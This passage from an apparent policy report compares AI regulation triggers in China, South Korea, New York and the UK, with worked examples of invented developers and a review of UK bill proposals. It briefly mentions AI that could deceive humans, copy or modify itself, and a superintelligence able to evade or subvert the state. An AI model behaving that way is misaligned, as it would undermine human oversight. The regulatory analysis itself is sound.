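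The provider must send its report to the local cyberspace office and the police through a national online platform before the service goes live. Officials review the report on paper and may inspect the company. If a service could seriously affect national security or public order, provincial authorities bring in experts.

Providers may have to repeat the assessment if a new technology changes the service's power to influence or mobilise people, if user numbers rise markedly, or if illegal content spreads despite existing safeguards. In the last two cases, they have 30 working days to report. Growth in users can therefore require a new assessment even if the model stays the same, while a larger training run requires one only if it changes the service's power over public opinion.

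Under the 2018 rules, the report must describe the service's hardware, software and location. But no duty in the rules depends on the amount of hardware, and providers don't have to report how much computation training took.

### Question banks and pass rates

The 2018 assessment predates chatbots. For generative AI, a national standard adds tests of the model itself. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports filing and registration, according to its introduction (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026).

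The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets, invading privacy and giving unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider builds three banks of questions and tests the model on samples from them:

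| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks related to core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. A model that answers acceptably exactly 90% of the time would pass a test of 1,000 randomly sampled questions only about half the time. To pass almost every time, it would need to answer acceptably about 92% of the time.

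A developer could pass the second bank's test by making a model refuse anything that mentions politics, but that model would fail the third. The third bank contains questions the model should answer about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and the model may refuse at most 15 in a sample of 300. It therefore has to give acceptable answers on subjects that a cautious developer would rather avoid.

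The standard also regulates the content of training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, the provider must sample it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". This rule applies regardless of how much data is used for training.

How strictly the authorities apply these standards is less certain. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the question bank sizes and both refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A provider could presumably propose a different test, but it would have to persuade the officials who handle its filing.

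### Full filing and lighter registration

The 2022 provisions set up a filing system for algorithms and already covered "generative or synthetic" ones. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) requires the provider to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. If the papers are complete, the authorities issue a filing number within 30 working days. The provider must report changes within ten working days and, if it closes the service, cancel the filing within 20 working days.

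The CAC runs a filing process specifically for generative AI services under the Interim Measures. Providers apply through their local cyberspace office, and the national office completes the filing. An earlier version of the testing standard, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required providers to submit their test report with the application. The filing seems closer to an approval than a formality. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, treats the security assessment as a pivotal step in bringing a product to market.

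A company whose app directly calls somebody else's filed model, through a programming interface or in some other way, only has to register with the local office. By 31 October 2026 companies had registered 955 such apps or functions. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 filings and 435 registrations, so over the next ten months filings rose by two-thirds while registrations more than doubled.

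The lighter route is only for services that "directly" call a filed model. A company that fine-tunes a filed model and serves its own version would probably need a full filing, because it isn't simply calling the original. China appears to have no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule for modifiers. A company building on an unfiled model, including most foreign ones, can't use the lighter route. The 2024 standard explicitly required services based on another company's foundation model to use a filed one, but the requirements in the 2025 standard don't repeat this.

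Once a service is running, its provider must show users which filed or registered service it uses, with the model's name and number. A provider that skips the algorithm filing first gets a warning and an order to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to the service and fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is about $14,000, even lower than Korea's, so a large company would worry more about the suspension.

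### A small model inside, a large one outside

Suppose a company puts a chatbot on a phone, using a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. That is less than a thousandth of the threshold in South Korea and New York, so neither place's compute rule would apply. China requires the company to file the service if it is open to the public and can influence opinion, even if the model runs on the phone itself. The 2025 standard's section on such models requires a filter on the device and regular updates to the filter's list of banned words.

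Three of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 ran on phones, as did seven of the 124 filed in July and August, according to *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) from the business news outlet 第一财经. The outlet also reported on 9 November that Apple had completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

The Interim Measures don't apply to a laboratory that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP but lets only its own engineers use it, because it offers no generative AI service to the public. The laboratory therefore has no such service to file, though China's general laws on data and cybersecurity still apply. It would still be a frontier developer under New York law.

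Services sold to other companies are harder to classify. The standard's definition of a service provider includes anyone who offers a model through a programming interface, so an interface that anyone can sign up for is probably covered. The rules probably don't cover a model that a developer installs in one steel company's control room.

### Why compute is not the trigger

Chinese officials don't seem to have explained publicly why they didn't set a compute threshold. They have stated aims that fit that choice, and outside scholars have described those aims, but each explanation below is inferred from the aims.

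The best-supported explanation is that the rules are mainly about content and public order. The 2018 rules give national security, social order and the public interest as their purposes. The 2022 provisions require regulators to grade algorithm services by their influence on opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of data and degree of interference in users' behaviour. The list has no measure of model size, though it was an obvious place for one. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* finds that the Interim Measures are particularly concerned with the safety of information content. Rogier Creemers, who translated the 2018 rules for DigiChina, wrote that the government's idea of cybersecurity includes the danger of destabilising public opinion. China Media Project, a research group, likewise read the 2018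 rules as covering any service that could set the public agenda or support collective action. Training compute is a poor measure for these purposes, because a small model can write a forbidden slogan as well as a large one can, and the size of the audience matters more.

By 2023 the CAC also had local offices, a form of security assessment and a filing system for algorithms, which it only had to extend to chatbots. A compute threshold would have required officials to check a quantity they had never measured. This explanation, too, is an inference from the order in which the rules appeared. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes the same pattern more generally in 陈磊 (2026), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, an interview in the newspaper Legal Daily. Zhi says China began with small, quick, targeted rules and is building a fuller system from them.

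Industrial policy might also explain why China hasn't added a compute rule for its largest developers, but it can't explain why the existing rules reach so many small ones. Officials openly encourage large models and computing power. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 lists computing power among the common inputs to AI that new laws should secure. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, cited models with about a trillion parameters from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as signs of progress. A government that promotes large models may not want to single them out for extra duties. But a threshold of 10^26 operations would have burdened very few Chinese companies, if any, while the filing rules burden hundreds.

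A shortage of advanced chips is the most speculative explanation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that export controls can decide whether a country's firms get advanced semiconductors, but it doesn't connect this to China's choice of trigger. It cites DeepSeek's report that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. An H800 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so at 40% of that speed the run took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of a 10^26 threshold. The same paper puts the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026, so a 10^26 threshold could miss some very capable models, as CCIA had pointed out about Korea's rule. But a Chinese regulator could have chosen a lower number, so the shortage is a reason against copying 10^26, not against using compute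 at all.

### The scholars' draft that mentions compute

A draft Chinese AI law written by scholars includes extra scrutiny based on training compute, but the legislature has not adopted it. As far as its text shows, the scholars wrote it on their own initiative. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a draft Chinese AI law, the American executive order and the EU's AI Act had all explicitly adopted such scrutiny.

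A university institute published the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in March 2024 as a "draft for suggestions from scholars". Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the group of seven that wrote it. Six of the seven work at universities and one at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The official testing standard also lists Zhang as a drafter, so the group had some connection with the people who write China's rules.

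Article 50 creates a category called "critical AI". It includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that greatly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and any foundation model that has "reached a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The clause gives no numbers. Because of the word "and", a model seems to have to meet all three conditions, so a huge model with hardly any users might not be covered. In California and New York, the number of users makes no difference.

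The status also wouldn't be automatic, because under Articles 53 and 62 the authorities would identify critical AI and notify the provider, who would then have seven working days to register. Developers and providers would have to set up a security department, assess risks at least once a year, report the results, prepare an emergency plan and tell users about risks they found. Officials could test the systems at random. The clause shows that Chinese legal scholars consider compute a sensible part of a definition, but it sets no compute figure. The level would depend on standards that regulators would write later and adjust as technology changed, so a developer could not tell from the draft whether its model was covered.

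A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a rival draft, a model law that takes a different approach. Its first version, translated by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), proposed a National AI Office to stop several agencies from regulating the same thing. The latest version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, would require licences for activities on a "negative list" and registration for others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the model law centralised and precautionary, and the draft by Zhang's group flexible and tiered. Lingfeng Zhu and Yue Zhu, who co-wrote that paper, also worked on the model law, which makes the paper's favourable description of the Zhang draft more credible.

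### Frontier risks and the national law

Chinese official documents discuss the dangers that compute thresholds are meant to address. Under the 2024 version of the testing standard, providers were to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for models that could help write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. These warnings came with no test or number, and they are missing from the requirements of the 2025 standard. None of the 31 risks in that standard mentions such weapons or loss of control. A model could therefore pass all three question banks without anyone testing whether it can help a user make a pathogen.

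TC260, the committee that drafted the standard, also adopted an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version in September 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The framework is guidance, so a compute figure in it would not create a legal duty.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its AI provision is broad. When the amendment had its second reading, Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) summarised the provision as support for basic research, key technologies and AI infrastructure, along with better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety regulation. The provision is a statement of policy and contains no size test for models. The main new AI rules of 2026 in the Han Kun overview again regulate a type of product, in this case services that imitate human companions. As of early December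 2026, China does not appear to have adopted any rule with a compute trigger for frontier models.

A national AI law could still add a training-compute threshold. On 11 May 2026, the State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee published plans that both include a law on the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plan lists it among projects that need more research and drafting, which legislators will review only if circumstances allow. Cities and provinces are already passing AI laws, which *AI立法地方探路* (瞭望 2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook, describes as trial runs for national safety rules. The NDRC promised in July, and again in November, to speed up work on the national law. As of 4 November, China still had no nationwide law devoted to AI, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃建行 2026) in the business magazine Caixin.

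## Three developers tested against the Korean, New York and Chinese rules

Companies A, B and C are invented, along with their models, budgets and customers. Company A trains a large model and publishes its weights for anyone to download. Company B trains A's model much further and sells access to a few businesses under contract. Company C distils a small model from another lab's large one and opens a chatbot to the public. All three have users or customers in South Korea, New York and mainland China.

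Developer A probably has no duties under any of these rules. Developer C has to file its chatbot in China but falls below the compute thresholds in South Korea and New York. Developer B is harder to classify because it passes 10^26 operations only if A's training counts towards B's total.

### The arithmetic

A's model has 400 billion parameters, all of them active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

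6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

B, which had revenue of $200 million last year, trains the same model on 30 trillion more tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Together the two runs come to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 8% over the threshold, though neither company reaches it alone.

For C, the starting point is its budget of $8 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, that buys 4 million chip-hours:

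(4 × 10^6) × (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. C's teacher model took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. At the same chip price, A's run costs $50 million and B's costs $100 million.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
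| Total for the model, including earlier training | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| South Korea, Article 32 (in force; counting rule still a draft) | Not covered | Probably passes the compute condition; covered only if the other two also hold | Not covered |
| New York, text signed in December 2025 (since replaced) | Not covered | Not covered at $2 an hour; probably covered at a higher price | Model covered, but C has no duties |
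| New York, amended text (from 1 January 2027) | Not covered | Probably not covered; at most, the lighter duties | Not covered |
| China, filing (in force) | Probably not needed | Probably not needed | Needed |

Developer A stays below 10^26 FLOP on any likely count. Using a model of the same size to rewrite its training text would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and counting repeated calculations in its hardware logs would raise the main run to 4.8 × 10^25. The total would still be only 6 × 10^25.

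### Whether A's training counts towards B's total

In South Korea, the original model's training compute probably counts toward B's total. Article 32 refers to the cumulative computation used for training and does not specify who performed it, and the draft notice counts "all training-related computation". BSA also reads the notice as making a modifier responsible even when the original model was below the threshold, which is possible only if the earlier training counts. B retrains every parameter, so its changes should qualify as the "substantial modification" that the notice requires.

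Article 32 applies to B only if it also meets the technology and risk conditions. B exceeds the compute threshold by only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of training for this model. If 4 trillion of its 30 trillion tokens proved faulty and B went back to a copy of the model saved before it used them, the draft would let B leave out that training because it contributed nothing to the final model. The total would then fall to 9.84 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. But if A had used a model to rewrite its training text, which B could learn only from A, the extra 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the total back up to about 1.1 × 10^26.

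The amended bill published by the New York State Senate defines the model separately from the developer. A model's total compute includes "the original training run" and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The bill doesn't specify who must have done the original run, and the preceding model could be another company's. B's model, with a total of 1.08 × 10^26 operations, is therefore probably a frontier model.

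A frontier developer, however, is a person who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the same specification. B used 7.2 × 10^25, so on the plainest reading the model would be a frontier model under New York's rules but would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report on it.

A state lawyer could argue the opposite, that B "used" A's computing power when it started from A's model, because the specification counts the original run. But then a start-up that spent $500 fine-tuning a published frontier model would also be a frontier developer, which legislators probably did not want.

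Law firms' summaries don't settle whether New York's law covers B. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, but B does more than that. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that later training can push a model over the threshold, and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

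Each trillion tokens adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to this model's training compute. B crosses the threshold after about 26.7 trillion tokens if A's training counts, and after about 41.7 trillion if it doesn't. B trains on 30 trillion tokens, so it crosses only if A's training counts.

The counting method could also change the answer. If B's chips repeat the whole forward calculation to save memory, its logs will record 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^25. Crashed runs that add another 5% would bring B to 1.008 × 10^26 from its own computation alone. New York's definitions don't specify whether to use the formula or the logs, or whether to count repeated and failed work.

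This question matters little for B in New York. With $200 million in revenue, B would have only the lighter duties and would not face the main civil penalties. The transparency report is short and would contain little that a company wouldn't put on its website anyway. B could publish one, prepare to report incidents, and state that it does not consider itself a frontier developer.

### What the first New York text would have done to B

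The New York State Senate's earlier bill, signed in December 2025, counted the operations used to train a model but did not expressly require the developer to perform them all, so A's training would probably have counted towards the operations test.

The cost test covered only the "final training run", presumably B's run of 50 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that run costs exactly $100 million, but the text required more than that. At $2.10, it costs $105 million, which would have made B a large developer with all the duties in the bill, including the ban on unsafe releases. The amendment therefore matters more to B than to A or C, since B could have gone from the heaviest duties to none.

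Cooley's comparison is unreliable on the first text. It lists a yearly outside audit and protections for employees who report safety concerns, but the bill that Hochul signed contained neither.

### Could two companies split a training run?

If A's training doesn't count towards B's total in New York, two companies might try to stay under the threshold by dividing one large run between them. But the amended law's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so if A and B planned both stages together, the state could treat them as one person that used 1.08 × 10^26 operations. That argument would be hard to make if B simply downloaded A's published weights.

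The same question arises within a corporate group. The law adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but not expressly their computation. Two subsidiaries could each use 7 × 10^25 operations to train the same model. The state would have to rely on the words about acting in concert, which should be easier to apply to companies with the same owner. In South Korea, splitting the run wouldn't help if operations are counted per model rather than per developer.

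### Why only China requires C to file

C has to file in China because its chatbot is open to the public and can influence opinion. It runs its own model, so it can't use the lighter registration for apps that directly call a filed model. A and B would also have to file if they launched similar chatbots there. If a customer put B's model into a public app in China, the customer would probably need a full filing because B's model is not on the register. Chinese customers may therefore want B to file anyway.

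In South Korea and New York, C's training is less than 6% of the threshold. The computation used to generate C's training text with the teacher hardly changes this. If the teacher has 400 billion active parameters, it performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. It would have to generate about 118 trillion tokens to bring C's total to 10^26, more than three times as much text as C used in total.

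C has a lighter duty in South Korea, where companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and must label its output. Shin & Kim describe this duty as separate from the compute rule.

New York's first text would have covered C's model if its abilities were close enough to the teacher's and its final run cost more than $5 million. C spent $8 million, so the model would not have been covered if at least $3 million of that went to experiments. In either case, C spent too little to have duties.

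C could comply with all three regimes without testing whether its chatbot has acquired dangerous biology or hacking skills from the teacher model, because the tests China requires mostly concern content.

### Records to keep during training

A developer that keeps the following records should be able to answer most questions from all three authorities:

- **Size of each run.** Total and active parameters, tokens, and start and end dates, for the main run and every later stage.
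- **Hardware use.** The type and number of chips, hours, measured speed, and whether the software repeated calculations. The developer should log crashed and repeated work separately, so that it can include or exclude it.
- **Other computation.** Data preparation, experiments, reinforcement learning and safety training, with a note made at the time on what each contributed to the final model. Korea's draft exception depends on this, and a company will struggle to prove it a year later.
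- **Earlier developers.** The name and version of any model the company started from, its parameters and tokens, and any agreement with its developer about sharing the training. A signed statement from that developer would be better than an estimate.
- **Distillation.** The teacher's name, how much text it produced, and whether the student began from a copy of the teacher's weights.
- **The crossing date.** When the total reached 10^26, and when the company first planned to go that far. In New York the intention can be enough once training has begun. South Korea's first reporting deadline runs from the date when the company confirms that its system is covered, so it should record that too.
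- **Revenue.** Gross revenue for each calendar year, including affiliates.
- **Capabilities and risks.** How the model compared with the leading ones at release, and what dangers the company's tests found. These bear on Korea's other two conditions.
- **Users and data sources.** Who can use the service in China, how many do, and what the company found when it sampled each source of training text before collecting from it.

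Developers no longer need cloud prices under New York's amended law, but they may want to keep a record of them in case another state adopts a cost test.

### Questions the texts leave open

South Korea's act applies to companies that "provide" AI or products based on it, which leaves in-house use unclear. In November 2026, 김 reported an example from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank provides customers with loans, not AI, so it might conclude that it is neither a developer nor a deployer. Kang did not endorse that reading and asked for clearer definitions to rule it out. If that reading were correct, B might avoid Article 32 by keeping its model for its own staff. That wouldn't help B in New York, where coverage depends on training the model.

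Distillation is also harder to classify when a developer removes parts of the teacher and trains what is left, because the student then starts with some of the teacher's weights. Neither Article 32 nor the quoted parts of the draft notice says whether the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total. If it does, C meets Korea's compute condition after a small training run of its own. In New York, such a student might count as a modified version of the teacher and therefore as a frontier model. C would still have used far too little compute to be a frontier developer, unless the state also attributed the teacher's training to C.

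It is unclear whether China requires C to use a filed model as its teacher. The 2024 testing standard had an explicit rule on using filed models, but that rule may not have covered a student trained only on a model's outputs, and the current standard doesn't repeat it. C should ask its local cyberspace office before paying for training, especially if the teacher is foreign.

South Korea's technology condition doesn't specify when a model should be compared with the best ones. This is a problem for B, whose model might match the best when training begins but trail them by the time B sells access to it. In its final notice, the ministry could set a date for the comparison and explain how someone who modifies a model should count training they can't see. In New York, DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to specify whether a company like B is a frontier developer.

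## The United Kingdom: how a frontier AI bill could define what it covers

UK law has no training-compute threshold, and by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create one. Ministers have talked since 2024 about binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but they have not decided how a law would define those models. A campaign group has written its own bill, which uses compute very differently from the laws in South Korea and New York.

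### From a possible proxy to a King's Speech without a bill

In February 2024 the Conservative government responded to a consultation on AI regulation. It left most AI to existing regulators but considered future duties for developers of highly capable general-purpose models. It discussed using training compute, alongside tests, as a possible proxy for a model's capability, but did not propose a numerical threshold.

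*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, quotes the government's existing definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so any compute figure used in its place would need regular updating.

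Labour went further in its manifesto for the 2024 election. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a line quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim of legislating for the developers of the most powerful models. By September the government was drafting a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Press reports said it would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute, the state's model-testing body, into an arm's-length organisation. (The institute has since changed its name to the AI Security Institute.)

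The bill didn't appear. Evidence submitted to the UK Parliament in October 2025 reported a rumour that ministers had delayed a consultation until the new year. It also quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Legislators can exclude today's models quite simply by setting a compute threshold above the largest training run so far. Writing a capability test for abilities that no model yet has is much harder.

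In December 2025 LabourList blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill, according to SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026), a summary for technology lawyers. AI came up only within other bills, such as one that would let businesses test products under controlled conditions. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July (Carnegie, 2026), he inherited a legislative programme with no frontier AI bill.

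### Where the idea of a British threshold comes from

Some research papers suggest that the UK already regulates by compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari groups the UK with the EU and the United States as places whose frontier rules are based on training compute, and writes that British regulation "operates around comparable benchmarks". The paper's table of thresholds lists a British "code of practice" without a figure and marks it as emerging and non-statutory.

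Ansari's only source for the benchmarks is *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman on Britain's approach to AI regulation. Ansari cites no act, regulation or government document. A developer deciding whether British law covers its model can therefore ignore the supposed benchmarks, though data protection, equality, consumer and copyright law still apply to AI companies.

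### What a bill could measure

The Tony Blair Institute's September 2024 paper compares several ways of deciding which models a bill should cover. It calls compute thresholds an "imperfect proxy for risk" and gives the usual arguments for and against them. It also considers the $100 million training-cost test in California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed. That test would spare start-ups and academics, but it would weaken as prices fell and would miss small models built for a harmful purpose.

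According to the paper, the law will probably need a "dynamic composite" threshold, which combines several imperfect measures and changes over time. The paper does not specify how to combine them, though the choice greatly affects which models are covered. New York's first text required a model to meet both a compute test and a cost test, while Illinois's SB 3444 requires only one of the two.

In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a paper from an Oxford workshop, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) instead proposed a test based on harm. Their clause would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, so that the law could reach foreign developers in an emergency without claiming authority over everything they did. The clause would work well as a backstop, but less well as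 the main test of who has routine duties. A company has to study its model before it knows what harm is foreseeable, a problem South Korea's risk condition shares, and a careless company might foresee very little.

The bill could instead list developers by name, as Labour's "handful of companies" suggests. The reported plan to make voluntary commitments binding also suggests a list, since 16 companies had signed such commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A list would make clear who was covered without anyone having to count training operations, but it would miss new laboratories until somebody added them. Binding only the companies that had volunteered would also discourage others from signing the next pledge.

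Three hypothetical models show how much these options differ. The first is a general-purpose model from a new laboratory, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and as capable as any in the world. The second is a small model, distilled with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The third is a model from a well-known company, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that rivals have since overtaken.

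| Test in the bill | New laboratory's model | Small hacking model | Overtaken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| As capable overall as the best models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous skill in a specific field | Depends on test results | Covered | Depends on test results |
| Developer on a list | Not until somebody adds it | Not covered | Covered |
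| Substantial and foreseeable harm to the UK | Depends on its risks | Probably covered | Depends on its risks |

Only the tests of dangerous skills and of harm cover the small model, and both require somebody to examine it first. The government would need a reason to examine that model rather than thousands of others. Training compute can be a reason to examine large models but not this one, so a bill that relied on compute alone would need a power to designate smaller models, as the EU has.

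### Who should choose the number

The Tony Blair Institute advised the government to keep any threshold figure out of the act. Parliament would decide the aims and powers, and departments, regulators and technical bodies would set the thresholds after consulting experts. The institute called it "premature" to fix thresholds in an act before anyone had worked out how to combine the measures. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop tests and give advice but not to regulate, because companies might cooperate less with a regulator.

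The main argument for this arrangement is that ministers can usually change a regulation much faster than Parliament can amend an act. The drawback is that Parliament would vote for the power without knowing how many companies it would cover. Developers would also find it harder to plan a training run, as BSA complained about South Korea. The EU put a figure in its act and let the Commission amend it, which seems better than either extreme because companies had a number from the first day.

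The paper also urged the government to stay consistent with both the EU and the United States. Even then, a British bill could not have matched both thresholds, because they were ten times apart. Today it could copy the figure that California, New York, Illinois and South Korea share. That would require little extra work from the developers, since they already have to measure their training compute against it.

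The two groups disagreed more about timing than about definitions, although Jakob Mökander and Robert Trager helped write both papers. The Tony Blair Institute warned against rushing and noted that most AI development happens outside the UK, so rules that only delayed a model's British release would do little for safety. It still thought early 2025 might be an ideal time to introduce the bill. In December 2024, Caputo and colleagues urged the government to act at once, while few countries had frontier rules, because other countries might copy a good British law or companies might follow it worldwide. That opportunity has mostly passed now that other governments have acted, though the UK can still write a useful law.

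### The Sobel bill counts hardware

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, wrote the bill with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI regards the bill as a first step towards an international treaty.

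ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an ASI system by its abilities, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The amount of training does not determine whether a system meets this definition, so the ban can apply even to a system trained with little compute.

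Under the bill, the Home Secretary "must by regulations specify compute" as a "precursor resource", meaning a measurable input that is essential to developing ASI. The bill defines compute as the *capacity* to perform operations on chips designed mainly for AI work. This covers the hardware someone has available, measured in FLOP/s, rather than training compute. A company that bought 50,000 chips and never ran them would therefore have a large amount of compute under the bill's definition, even though it would have used none under New York's.

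The duties that follow fall on whoever supplies or controls the hardware in the UK, such as a cloud company:

1. The Home Secretary designates a provider, giving priority to those with a significant share of national capacity, and adds it to a public register.
2. The provider records who its customers are, how much compute each receives and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. Officials can ask to see these records.
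3. At regular intervals, the provider reports its total capacity, any major change in how it is distributed, and the share that goes to each large customer.
4. Any provider, designated or not, must tell the Home Secretary if it knows or suspects that a customer is using its hardware to commit an offence under the act.

A provider that fails in these duties without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty. One that deliberately hides information commits a crime.

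The bill contains no compute figure. The closest thing to a threshold is the share of a provider's capacity above which a customer appears in the provider's regular reports, and the Home Secretary would set that share later. Because it is a proportion, customers with very different amounts of compute could be reported alike. If the share were 10%, a provider with 100,000 H100 chips would report a customer with 10,001 of them, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 289 days at 40% of peak speed. A provider with 1,000 H100s would also report a customer with 101, which would need almost 80 years to reach the same total at that speed.

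Suppose a laboratory rents 9,000 chips from each of three large providers. It never uses more than 10% of any provider's capacity, so none of them reports it, yet its 27,000 chips together could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 107 days. Officials could find the laboratory by requesting all three providers' customer records and adding up its chips. If the threshold were a fixed amount of capacity, such as 5,000 chips or the equivalent, all three providers would report the laboratory automatically, and the small provider's customer would not be reported.

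A laboratory that owns its chips might escape some of this too. The bill covers a person who "controls" compute, so the Home Secretary could designate such a laboratory and require it to report its total capacity. But the customer records cover those a provider makes compute available to, and a company that uses only its own chips may have no customers to list.

Monitoring computing capacity lets officials see a large cluster before anyone has trained a dangerous model on it. It also covers hardware that runs finished models, which training-compute thresholds leave out. The disadvantage is that a record of who rents the chips doesn't show whether they are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

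### What would follow from a large amount of compute

Unlike passing New York's threshold, renting a huge cluster would not automatically impose duties on the customer under Sobel's bill, and it would not be an offence. The government would mainly use the rental to decide where to look.

The offences depend on what a developer is trying to do. The bill lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Work designed to improve an AI system's ability to do any of these independently would count as work designed to facilitate ASI, which would be a crime. An individual could receive a life sentence, and a company a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intentionally pursuing AI research that is largely directed by AI systems would carry the same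 penalties.

These clauses cover systems far less capable than superintelligence. A security company that trained a small model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks by breaking into them autonomously would seem to be improving a precursor skill. Under the bill, a beneficial purpose is no defence to a charge of intentional development. A compute threshold would at least have excluded this company, since its training run would be tiny.

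Regulations could still introduce a training-compute threshold. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers, and could prescribe "thresholds or indicators" that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a skill had materially improved. A minister might try to include a training-compute figure among them. The figure would then work a little like the EU's presumption, but it would be evidence in a criminal case instead of a trigger for additional obligations.

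The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop using particular hardware, either through a suspension notice, for a suspected breach that risks contributing to ASI, or through an emergency direction. An emergency direction requires no breach. It depends on a precursor skill approaching a level that threatens national security, and lasts up to six months at a time. The bill as a whole therefore uses capability as its trigger and provides for compute to be monitored and, if necessary, shut off.

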